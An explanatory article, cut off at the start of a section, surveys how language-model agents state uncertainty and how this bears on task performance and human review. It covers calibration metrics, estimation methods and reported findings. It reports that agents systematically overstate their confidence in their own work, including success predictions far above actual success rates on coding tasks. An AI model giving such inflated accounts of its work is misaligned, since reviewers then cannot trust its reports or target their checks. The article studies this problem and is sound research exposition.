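# Stated uncertainty in language-model agents: its effect on task performance and on human review

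## What does it mean for an agent to state its uncertainty?

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal over several steps. At each step the model chooses an action, usually a call to a tool such as a database, a search engine or a payment system, and reads the result before choosing the next one. The full sequence of actions and observations on one task is the agent's trajectory. Developers can also require the model to write down how likely its work is to be right, either as a probability or in words. This estimate is the agent's stated confidence.

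Suppose an online shop runs an agent that issues refunds and edits customer records. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken, asks for a refund, and mentions that she has since moved. The agent finds her account from her email address and attaches a confidence of 98% to that step. It opens her order history (97%), which contains two kettles. It then refunds $60 to the card on file (90%) and overwrites the address in her record (70%).

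*τ-bench* (2024) is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, for systems very like this one. Its agent serves simulated retail and airline customers through database tools. The retail rules, which appear in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), let the agent cancel or change pending orders, return or exchange delivered ones, and change addresses, but only after it lists the details and the customer says yes. The agent may make only one return or exchange on a delivered order, so if it exchanges an item for the wrong one, the customer cannot make another return or exchange on that order.

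People claim two benefits for stated confidence. The first is that the agent does its task better. Having to write 70% beside the address change may lead it to reread the message, ask which address the customer means, or leave the record alone. The second is that the shop's staff find more of the agent's mistakes. If they have time to check twenty of every hundred actions, they could start with the ones the agent was least confident about instead of picking at random. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar possibility in hospitals, where a diagnostic agent would run on its own when its uncertainty was low and call in a doctor when its uncertainty had built up.

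Stating uncertainty could help human reviewers without affecting the agent's task performance, or the reverse. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) compares against a baseline in which the model writes its confidence after choosing an action, and the history it reads at later steps omits that number. Such a number might help a reviewer a good deal, but it can hardly affect how the agent does the task.

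In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) sorted 120 papers by date and found that research on the uncertainty of agents barely existed before 2024. Earlier work dealt mostly with single answers to single questions. Mistakes matter more with agents because an early one can affect later steps. For example, an agent that opens the wrong customer's account may then refund the wrong person, even if it processes the refund correctly. Some actions, such as a payment, may also be hard or impossible to reverse.

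### What the confidence is about

A figure of 90% beside the refund means little unless the reader knows what it measures. It may apply to the action alone. In *Towards Reducible Uncertainty Modeling for Reliable Large Language Model Agents* (2026), the preprint of the same work, Oh and colleagues prompt the model for the probability that its current response or action is correct, given the conversation so far. Matsnev asks for something slightly different, the agent's confidence that the action moves the task towards completion, given its present understanding of the task. A needless but harmless look-up would count as correct under the first definition but arguably not as progress under the second.

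The confidence may instead concern the whole task, such as whether the customer will end up with the right refund and the right address. τ-bench checks this automatically. According to *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking the evaluators of agents, software compares the final state of the database with a known goal state and also checks that the agent told the customer what it had to. Predictions about whole tasks can be far off. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents running the Gemini model predicted a success rate of 77% on tasks they had just finished, but the true rate was 22%.

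Single actions have no such measure, so someone must judge each one. Oh and colleagues found that only four of the 44 agent benchmarks they examined grade every turn. Without those grades, the team averages an agent's confidence over its turns and compares the average with the outcome of the whole task. This does not test whether the agent's 90% confidence in the refund was justified.

An agent can also be uncertain about what the user is requesting. It may be justifiably 96% confident that it can refund a kettle without error, even though nothing in the conversation establishes which of two kettles the customer means. Matsnev therefore asks the model for two numbers at each step, its confidence in the action and a *request uncertainty* from 0 (the goal is fully specified) to 1 (critical details are missing). A single number cannot distinguish low confidence because many products look alike,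 which calls for care, from low confidence because the customer asked for "a shirt" without naming a size, which calls for a question. If the two kettles are equally likely, the chance that the customer gets the refund she wanted is half of 96%, or 48%. Which figure the model should state depends on whether the developer asked about processing a refund without error or about giving the customer the refund she wanted.

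### Kinds and sources of uncertainty

Statisticians have long divided uncertainty in two. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the matter itself, as with the fall of a fair coin, and more knowledge would leave it where it was. The division has an exact form. Take all the models that fit the training data and let each give its own probabilities for the answer. Then

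total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each model + disagreement between models

where the first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second the epistemic part. The usual unit is the bit: a fair coin carries one bit of uncertainty and a certain outcome none. Suppose the question is whether the shop accepts returns of opened kettles. If half the models give a certain yes and half a certain no, the average prediction is 50:50 and the whole bit is epistemic. If every model gives 50:50, the average prediction is the same and the whole bit is aleatoric. For language models the formula runs into a practical snag, which Lin and colleagues point out. A company deploys one trained model, and a single model leaves no room for disagreement, so the formula puts everything down to chance, plain ignorance included.

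Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not suit interactive agents, partly because specialists define the terms in contradictory ways. When only two models remain plausible and they disagree completely, epistemic uncertainty is maximal if defined as disagreement between models, but close to zero if defined by the number of models still plausible. They also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two kinds had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice the estimates captured much the same thing. A defender of the division could reply that these problems call for better definitions and estimators.

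The rest of the case is harder to classify. Before the agent asks anything, the conversation does not determine which kettle the customer means, so the uncertainty is irreducible on that information, and hence aleatoric. But one question would settle it, which makes it epistemic. If she does not reply, it becomes aleatoric again. Kirchhof and colleagues adopt the conclusion Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen reached about engineering models in 2009, that the labels record which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce. I think the distinction is still meaningful, but it depends on the actions available, and an agent talking with a customer has more available actions than a program that sorts photographs. Kirchhof and colleagues grant that the terms remain useful in training, for instance in choosing which examples to label next.

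Instead of the two traditional categories of uncertainty, Kirchhof and colleagues propose that researchers study what the user left unspecified, how an agent should ask about it, and how it should describe any remaining doubt. Unclear requests are common enough to deserve study. Min and colleagues found ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries. For describing the remaining doubt, Kirchhof and colleagues prefer an explanation of the competing possibilities to a probability alone, except when the recipient is another program. This exception applies to review queues, since software that sends every refund below 85% confidence to a person needs a number. The person who opens the case would still learn more from an explanation such as "there are two kettles".

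Oh and colleagues share the complaint and offer a general framework. They write the uncertainty of a whole trajectory as a sum:

U(trajectory) = U(task and opening request) + Σ [U(action) + U(observation)]

Each term in the sum is conditional on what came before. The opening request adds the uncertainty between the two kettles, each action adds the spread among the things the agent might do next, and each observation adds the spread among the replies the customer or the database might give. A system that answers one question is the special case with one action and no further observations. Confidence in the action covers little of the sum, since it leaves out the uncertainty in the request and in the observations.

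The usual measures of uncertainty add up terms that are never negative, so the total cannot fall as the conversation goes on, even though asking "which kettle?" should lower it. In the preprint, Oh and colleagues sketch a remedy in which a well-grounded look-up or question reduces the total by the amount of information the reply carries about the original request. Other actions, such as writing to the database, still add to the total. They present this as a prototype, and moved it to an appendix in a later revision. Another unsolved problem is that uncertainty about the next action can be high but harmless, for example when the agent could equally well check the address or the order first. Oh and colleagues concede that one cannot tell from the number alone whether the agent lacks knowledge or has several good options.

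A more practical approach is to sort uncertainty by its source and by what would reduce it. Lin and colleagues distinguish five sources, which the refund agent can illustrate.

| Source | In the refund agent's work | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | The customer has bought two kettles | Ask her |
| Missing knowledge | The model lacks the shop's rule on opened goods | Look it up, or hand the case over |
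| Tools and environment | The order database returns an old delivery status | Query again, or check another source |
| Accumulated error | The agent opened the wrong account at the start | Go back and plan afresh |
| Other agents | A second agent approves the refund on the same mistaken evidence | Weigh the claims, keep dissenting views |

Lin and colleagues classify an ambiguous request as aleatoric uncertainty, which is the irreducible kind, but they recommend asking a question that would reduce it. They acknowledge that interaction blurs the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty, as their table shows.

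### Calibration and discrimination

Any confidence an agent states can be compared with what happened. Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the agent is right, so that 80% of the actions given 80% confidence are right, and likewise for every other value the agent uses. If the refund agent gives 90% confidence to 100 actions and 70 of them are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

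The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average of such gaps. An analyst groups the actions by stated confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and weights it by the group's share of all actions:

ECE = Σ (actions in group ÷ all actions) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If the agent takes another 300 actions at 60% confidence and gets 180 right, the gap for that group is zero. The ECE across all 400 actions is then 5 points, because the 100 actions above have a gap of 20 points and make up a quarter of the total. This low figure can be misleading, since all of the error is in the actions that a reviewer would be most inclined to approve without checking. The ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the actions, and Lin and colleagues warn that this choice can change which method scores best.

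To choose which actions to check, a reviewer needs an agent's confidence to have *discrimination*, the degree to which right actions get higher confidence than wrong ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the reviewer choose because it is the same for every action. Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right action has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Constant confidence scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

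The *Brier score* depends on both calibration and how well the agent's confidence separates right actions from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right action counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence in each of 100 actions and 70 of them are right. Each right action contributes 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, for an average of 0.25. If the agent had stated 70% for every action, the score would have been 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is due to miscalibration and equals the square of the 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy. To score below 0.21 at the same accuracy, the agent would have to state higher confidence, on average, in its right actions than in its wrong ones.

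The measures can disagree about which agent is better. Imagine three versions of the refund agent, each right on 80 actions out of 100.

| Version | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors found by checking the 20 least confident actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80% on everything | 0 points | 0.16 | 0.5 | 4 on average (the choice is random) |
| Sorted | 95% on 80 actions, 76 of them right; 20% on the other 20, 4 of them right | 0 points | 0.07 | 0.875 | 16 |
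| Sorted but inflated | 99% on the same 80 actions; 90% on the same 20 | 17 points | 0.17 | 0.875 | 16 |

The inflated version has the worst ECE and a slightly worse Brier score than the constant one, but a reviewer with time for twenty checks would find four times as many errors with it as with the constant version. Only the ranking matters when the number of checks is fixed. Calibration matters when someone sets a cut-off in advance. For example, a rule that accepts every action with a stated confidence above 85% would accept all hundred of the inflated version's actions, including the twenty errors. An agent also needs a cut-off to decide whether to go ahead or ask the customer, so the claim about better work depends more on calibration than the claim about review does. Neither ranking nor calibration reflects how serious an error is, since all of these scores count a mistaken look-up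 and a mistaken refund as one error each.

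## How is an uncertainty estimate obtained from an agent?

The simplest way to get an estimate, such as the 90% beside the refund in the shop example, is to ask the model for one in the prompt. A developer can also compute an estimate from the probabilities the model gives to words, from how often repeated attempts agree, or from the model's internal state. These methods differ in how much access to the model they need and how many times they call it. Researchers developed them for single answers to single questions, and all of them are harder to use when the output is an action.

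### Stated confidence

Tian and colleagues published a prompt in 2023, still in use, that tells the model to give only its "best guess and the probability that it is correct (0.0 to 1.0)", as quoted in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026). A developer could instead ask for a grade such as "likely" or "doubtful", but someone then has to decide what number each grade stands for before software can apply a cut-off.

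Matsnev's prompt for a shopping agent asks the model to state its confidence in every action. At each step, the program sends the model the goal, the latest observation, the permitted actions and the history so far. The model must reply with four labelled fields: its reasoning, one action, a confidence from 0.0 to 1.0, and an explanation. The explanation can't be left empty and must cover the reasons for confidence, any concerns, information that may be missing and the other actions considered. For a refund, the last three fields might read "refund $60 to the card on file", "0.90" and "the order contains two kettles and the customer did not say which one broke". The program then extracts the confidence number and compares it with a cut-off.

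The order of the fields matters because each word a language model writes depends on the words before it. Matsnev therefore puts the estimate of request uncertainty before the action, where it can still lead the agent to ask a question. Another method uses a separate call, in which the model reads the finished action and writes only a number. This doubles the number of calls but leaves the agent's task prompt unchanged, and a different model could make the estimate.

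Asking an agent to state its confidence requires little extra computation. Lin and colleagues put the total at one ordinary pass through the model, since the number adds only a few words to a reply the agent was already writing. The weakness of stated confidence for actions is that the model has to predict how the outside world will respond. For example, whether a refund goes through depends partly on the payment system, and Lin and colleagues point out that the model may not have learned to predict such responses in training.

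The written explanation has limits too. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that a model could give a plausible reason for its answer while omitting the feature of the prompt that had swayed it. Lin and colleagues warn that a model produces its stated confidence in a similar way, so the numbers could match the success rate on average and still be weak evidence of what happened inside the model in a particular case. An explanation is most useful when it points to something a reviewer can check, which a statement like "I have verified the details" does not do.

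### The effect of wording and scale

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested the confidence scale from 0 to 100, which early work had treated as a neutral choice. They asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions, and it answered 79% of those correctly.

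Such clustering limits how finely a reviewer can rank actions. Suppose the refund agent gave a confidence of 100 to 68 of its 100 actions. A reviewer with time for twenty checks could choose them all from the other 32, but one with time for fifty would have to pick the last eighteen at random from the 68.

Models expressed confidence better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang scored each scale with a ratio from signal detection theory, in which 1 means that the confidence captures all the available information about which answers are right. Moving from 0–100 to 0–20 raised the ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. It rose for all seven models they tried, including one added as a check. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. The gain from 0–20 is modest but requires only a change of scale. It also makes sense, because a model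 that rounds to multiples of five on the 0–100 scale has only 21 values to choose from, so it loses no detail on the shorter scale. Changing the ends of the scale did not make the models use it more evenly. When the permitted range ran from 60 to 100, their answers still bunched near the top.

Small changes of wording appear to matter less. *Look It Up* (2025) had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet answer 100 queries under two versions of the confidence request, one asking the model to rate its confidence and the other to accompany its answer with a confidence score. Scores from the two versions correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, with and without web search. These correlations suggest that both wordings rank answers similarly, but they don't show that the same cut-off would work for both, because two sets of scores can correlate perfectly even if one is ten points higher throughout.

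Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, compared ten methods of estimating confidence on eleven models and reworded the instruction that told the model to answer the question. When the answer kept its meaning, stated confidence hardly changed. Its standard deviation across ten instructions was about 0.01 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.02 on PopQA, which asks about people, places and works of varying fame.

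Stated confidence also hardly changed when the answer changed. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much more the confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. For stated confidence, the extra difference was only 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA. An agent might therefore state 90% confidence in refunding the first kettle and 90% in refunding the second, though at most one of them is broken. Kim and Kang found much the same when they gave models ready-made answers and asked only for the probability. The models barely distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and they favoured wrong answers that they had produced themselves.

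These results suggest that stated confidence often tracks how hard the question is more than whether the answer is right. Ordinary scores can hide this. Xia and colleagues simulated an estimator that was given the difficulty of every question and ignored the answers, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83 with almost no calibration error. In the shop, such a signal could direct staff to customers with difficult cases, but it would not help the agent choose between two possible refunds for the same customer. Taubenfeld and colleagues (2025) call the ability to tell right from wrong answers to the same question *within-question discrimination*. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that methods with good overall calibration often struggle with it.

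### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A developer who can see these probabilities can compute an estimate from them without asking the model for any further output. The developer can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, or take their geometric mean so that long answers don't score low merely because they are long. If three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71.

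Neither the product nor the geometric mean of the token probabilities works well on a tool call. Most of a call consists of fixed names and punctuation, which the model gives probabilities close to 1. Suppose a refund call has twenty tokens. Nineteen have probability 1, and the other, a digit that determines which of two kettles is refunded, has probability 0.5. The geometric mean is 0.97, which hides most of the uncertainty about the digit. The product is 0.5, but it would also be only 0.13 for a harmless message of 200 tokens at 0.99 each. A developer could look only at the tokens that fill in the order number, the amount and the card. But if the model has already written in its reasoning that it will refund the first kettle, the digit will have a probability close to 1 whether or not the choice was sound.

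Kim and Kang's main experiment showed that an answer's token probabilities depend heavily on the text that precedes it. They tested five open models of seven to nine billion parameters on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing the text before it. Average token confidence was 0.15 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.73 when it followed the prompt that had actually produced it. With the original prompt, token probabilities also ranked correct answers above wrong ones more reliably, raising AUROC from 0.57 to 0.76. Stated confidence for the same answers had an AUROC of 0.70, so it looked clearly better than token probabilities measured after the bare question but worse than those measured after the original prompt.

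Most of the change came from the instruction. Telling the model to give a short guess, with no mention of confidence, gave the two methods almost the same AUROC. Presumably a chat model given only a question is likely to answer in a full sentence, so it assigns a low probability to a bare name or date.

This complicates an older dispute over whether stated confidence or probabilities make the better estimate. Tian and colleagues (2023) reported that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, while Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better on less common questions. They may disagree partly because they measured confidence in different contexts. For an agent, the natural context to use is the one in which it wrote the action. In Kim and Kang's tests, token probabilities ranked answers best in that context, but they were too high on average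 in all twenty combinations, so they would need correction before being used with a fixed cut-off.

### Self-evaluation, or P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used token probabilities in another way. They showed a model a question and its own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and read off the probability of the token "True", which became known as P(True). For the refund agent, this would mean a second call containing the conversation, the proposed refund and a question about whether the refund is correct. The reply is one token long, but the model has to reread the whole history, and checking every step doubles the number of calls.

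P(True) expresses the whole judgement in one token, so the length and layout of the tool call no longer distort the estimate. In Xia and colleagues' tests, it was also among the methods that responded most to a change in the answer, with an extra difference of 0.18 on SciQ and 0.25 on PopQA. These differences are several times those for stated confidence, but still small.

Asking an agent whether its output is "true" makes sense for a statement about the return period, but not for an action such as an address look-up, which is neither true nor false. For actions, the developer has to ask about something more definite, such as whether the action is "permitted by the shop's rules" or "what the customer asked for", and the answer may depend on which is used. The agent also reviews its action from the same record it used to choose it, so it may miss an earlier mistake. If it opened the wrong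 customer's account, the history contains that customer's order, and a refund on it may seem correct.

### Agreement among samples

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A developer can run the prompt several times and use the share of runs that give the most common answer as the confidence estimate, a method called *self-consistency*. Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that agreement among the answers was more reliable than the confidence levels that the models generated when asked for them.

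Counting agreement requires a decision about which answers are the same. Suppose the refund agent has to say how long customers have to return an opened kettle, and the developer samples ten answers. Seven of them say thirty days in various wordings, two say fourteen days and one says that opened goods cannot go back. The agreement is 7 out of 10, or 0.7. *Semantic entropy*, a measure developed by Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024), uses the whole spread of meanings. If p is the share of samples with each meaning, then

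semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. Ten answers with the same meaning would have an entropy of zero. If the last three answers had each meant something different, the agreement would still be 0.7, but the entropy would rise to 0.94 nats. Without grouping by meaning, ten differently worded answers would count as ten outcomes and give 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples, even though most of them agree.

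Two answers go in the same group, and count as having the same meaning, if a second model finds that each implies the other. The method cannot detect an error that every sample shares. A model that has learned the wrong return period may give it in all ten samples, which produces an entropy of zero.

The number of model calls becomes a serious obstacle for agents, since drawing N samples at each of T steps takes N × T calls. Serving a customer in 20 steps with ten samples per step would take 200 calls, not counting any calls to compare the samples' meanings, and the customer would have to wait for them. A shop could avoid most of these calls by sampling repeatedly only before actions that change something. If three of the 20 steps write to the database, taking ten samples at each of those three and one at each of the others requires 47 calls.

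The grouping step is harder to repair. Lin and colleagues give the example of two SQL queries (commands that programs send to a database) that are worded differently but return the same result. Calls that look alike but have different effects are more dangerous. Refunds on orders 4471 and 4477 differ by one character but may pay different people. Even identical calls can have different effects, since repeating a refund pays the customer twice. For an agent that browses the web, whether two clicks are equivalent depends on its goal. A model that compares the meanings of sentences cannot settle these cases.

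Semantic entropy over actions therefore needs a rule for each kind of task. The shop could write one for refunds: two calls match if the order, amount and card match, even if the accompanying messages differ. For two read-only queries, it could run both and compare the results. Free browsing has no such simple test. Sampling complete trajectories avoids comparing single steps, but each run needs a separate copy of the shop's systems because ten runs on the live systems would issue the refund ten times. The runs may also differ because a tool or a customer responded differently, and Lin and colleagues note that this mixes the environment's randomness with the model's uncertainty.

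### Classifiers on internal states

As a model reads and writes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict from these numbers whether the output is right. Running a probe adds almost no computation to a step. Kossen and colleagues (2024) also trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a single pass, so repeated sampling is needed only for training.

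A probe's estimate depends on which hidden states it uses. Xia and colleagues tested one probe that uses the hidden states at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, and another that uses those at the end of the answer. The first reached an AUROC of 0.82 on PopQA, although its estimate could not depend on the answer, which makes it a real instance of the difficulty-only estimator in their simulation. The second reached 0.88 and responded somewhat to changes in the answer. For actions, a developer would want a probe that uses the hidden states after the model has written the tool call.

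Training a probe requires access to the model's internals and outputs labelled right or wrong. These labels are scarce for agents because few benchmarks grade individual turns. A probe could be trained on factual questions, where labels are plentiful, and then used on tool calls, but Lin and colleagues found no study in their collection that tested whether this works over long tasks. They did find a preprint that uses probes to stop agents early when a run is likely to fail, so probes may be useful for agents even if those trained on factual questions don't work on tool calls.

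### What closed interfaces allow

Most companies build agents on models they access through another company's interface. Matsnev writes that most such interfaces reveal neither token probabilities nor hidden states, and Oh and colleagues likewise say that probability-based methods cannot work with most of the leading models. The table shows what each method requires and gives AUROC figures from Xia and colleagues' experiments, averaged over their models. The call counts assume a 20-step task and exclude any calls needed to compare meanings.

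| Method | Access needed | Model calls | AUROC on SciQ | AUROC on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text only | 20, or 40 with separate calls | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | 20 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | 40 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Agreement among ten samples | Text only | 200 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Probe at the end of the answer | Hidden states, labelled examples | 20 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

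Stated confidence is the easiest estimate to obtain, but it ranked answers worst in Xia and colleagues' comparison. That result may understate how well current models do, because the comparison included models of the GPT-4o generation and earlier as well as some newer ones. Dai and Wang measured an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-5.2's stated confidence, though on different questions. Stated confidence can also mislead by being too high, which AUROC does not measure.

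Sampling can be used with agents on closed interfaces because it needs only the model's text output, and Lin and colleagues class it as suitable for closed models. Matsnev, however, lists it as inapplicable to these agents and concludes that prompting is the only practical family of methods for them. The obstacles to sampling are expense and delay, which a company might accept before a large payment but not before a look-up.

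The published methods for agents do not fit these limits very well. Zhang and colleagues list eight of them and the signal each uses. Most rely on entropy, token probabilities or related quantities, and none is listed as using stated confidence. A team building on a closed interface may be able to try only stated confidence, the method this literature has tested least.

### Combining signals

Different signals can make up for one another's weaknesses. Taubenfeld and colleagues proposed a simple combination in which each sampled line of reasoning votes for its answer with a weight that depends on its token probabilities. Suppose three samples choose the first kettle with a weight of 0.4 each and two choose the second with a weight of 0.9 each. The first kettle wins a plain vote by three to two, but the second wins the weighted vote by 1.8 to 1.2. Weighting helps only if the weights carry information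 about which answer is correct, and otherwise it can overturn a correct majority.

Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, tried to get more information about a model's confidence from fewer samples, using only text. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 difficult multiple-choice questions in medicine, science and other subjects without showing the options. For each question, they sampled four written lines of reasoning and split each into overlapping thirty-word passages. A separate model turned every passage into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings received similar lists. They used these lists to measure how close the reasoning had come to each hidden option. Confidence was high when the reasoning had come much closer to one option than to the others.

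This measurement was taken at the second-to-last passage because the last one often just repeats the chosen answer. On one set of science questions, the relation reversed at the last passage, and greater closeness to an option was associated with a lower chance that the option was right.

They added two other signals to this *geometry* signal. For *coverage*, another model proposed possible answers and a judge model checked whether the right one was among them. For *stated confidence*, the original model read its own reasoning and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Combining the three signals from four samples gave a median AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for plain agreement among eight samples, and the two methods used comparable resources overall. The combination did better in all six pairings of model and question set, although in two of them the margin was small enough to be due to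 chance.

Stated confidence contributed least. In a larger set of eighteen configurations with open-ended answers, coverage added information beyond the other two signals in all eighteen, geometry did so in sixteen, and stated confidence did so in six. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues recommend including stated confidence only where a test on the task at hand shows that it helps.

The headline gain may not carry over to a working system, because coverage, as the paper describes it, requires a judge to compare the proposed answers with the reference answer, and nobody has a reference answer while an agent is serving a customer. This objection applies less to the evidence for geometry. By itself, geometry beat agreement among an equal number of samples in nine of ten comparisons, and it still ranked answers better when the chosen answer was held fixed at the majority's pick. But it needs marked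 questions to set the conversion from distance to confidence, and a list of candidate answers to measure against. When the researchers replaced the real options with text taken from the model's own reasoning, the AUROC on the science questions fell below 0.5. They tested no agents, and a refund agent's possible actions include every order, amount and card, so someone would first have to find a way to draw up the list.

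## How far can an agent's stated confidence be believed?

Stated confidence is usually too high, most of all where the model is weakest. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five open models of three to eight billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with ten options each. The models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. The worst of them, Gemma-3-4B, answered 16% of the questions correctly, which implies an average stated confidence of about 94%. All five models were still overconfident when the prompt asked for a percentage instead of a probability between 0 and 1.

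These models were weak, and the test was too hard for them. Their accuracy ranged from 16% to 29%, while guessing would give 10%. On four easier sets of questions, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token probabilities, and sometimes better. This is partly because overconfidence depends on accuracy. A model that always states 90% confidence is overconfident by 75 points if it is right 15% of the time, and not at all if it is right 90% of the time. An overconfidence figure therefore describes a model on a particular kind of task.

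Stronger models state their confidence more accurately on single questions. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings of 100 were 21 points too high, although easier questions may explain part of the improvement.

Karmakar and Chatterjee also found that software sometimes could not read a rating. Under one of their five wordings of the task, Mistral-7B gave almost no usable ratings on three of the five question sets. Its average over all wordings would have hidden this failure by looking moderate.

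### Before, during and after a task

The gaps reappear when strong models work as agents. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* tested three leading models of early 2026 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. In each task, an agent has to repair or extend real software, and automatic tests determine whether it succeeded. The average solution changes 107 lines across four files. For each estimate, the researchers asked a new agent running the same model for the probability of success. This second agent could read the files but not run any code. Before the task, it saw only the description and the existing software. During the task it saw the record so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change.

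| Model | Actual success | Before | 25% of steps | 50% of steps | 75% of steps | After | After, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Claude's estimate three quarters of the way through the task is the only one in the table below the actual success rate. Confidence fell during the task about as much when agents went on to succeed as when they failed, so the decline doesn't show that they were getting better at telling which tasks they would solve. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on tasks it solved and by 38 on tasks it failed. A team that stopped runs whenever confidence dropped would also have stopped runs that were going to succeed.

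The estimates also ranked the tasks poorly. Before the work started, their AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini, where 0.5 is chance. After it was finished, the figures were 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51, so seeing the result didn't help. The researchers suspect that a plausible-looking change distracts the model from how hard the task was. In one case, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The first estimate was 45%, with a warning that the agent might not know the setting's exact name. After the work, the estimate rose to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the change failed.

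A hundred tasks are enough to show that the agents are overconfident, but not to establish these differences in ranking. The 95% interval for GPT's 0.58 runs from 0.46 to 0.70, which includes chance. The estimating agents also couldn't run the software's tests, which a programmer's own agent often can. Even so, the errors clearly lean towards overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%.

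Comparing predictions from several companies' models would not have exposed the problem. Before the work began, the three models agreed on whether the attempt would succeed or fail for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### The effect of tools

An agent learns about its progress from what its tools return, and some tools reveal mistakes better than others. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared three set-ups of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B: without tools, with a tool and instructions for using it, and with a tool it had been trained to use by trial and error. The tool was web search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. They measured the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups.

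| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool with instructions | Tool with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search, and less confident in them when it used code. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often stops with an error message, whereas a search almost always returns something, and the model may treat getting any result as support for its answer.

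The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. Each tool was tested on a different subject, so the contrast could partly reflect a difference between factual recall and mathematics. The untrained model was also bad at using code. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63% to 49% when it received the tool, and repeated error messages may have lowered its confidence. Even the trained model still stated nearly 90% confidence in its wrong mathematical answers. The comparison covers only one model, with three billion parameters, and larger models may react differently.

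The shop's tools are hard to classify. Xuan and colleagues group database queries with the tools that check the model's work, because a badly formed query produces an error. But a well-formed query on the wrong customer's account produces no error, so if their explanation is right, the query's success could make the agent more confident in a refund to the wrong person.

### What the number reflects

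Four studies from 2026 examine where stated confidence comes from and what it correlates with. All four use single questions rather than agents' actions. Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind is the lead author of three, so the studies are less independent than four from separate teams.

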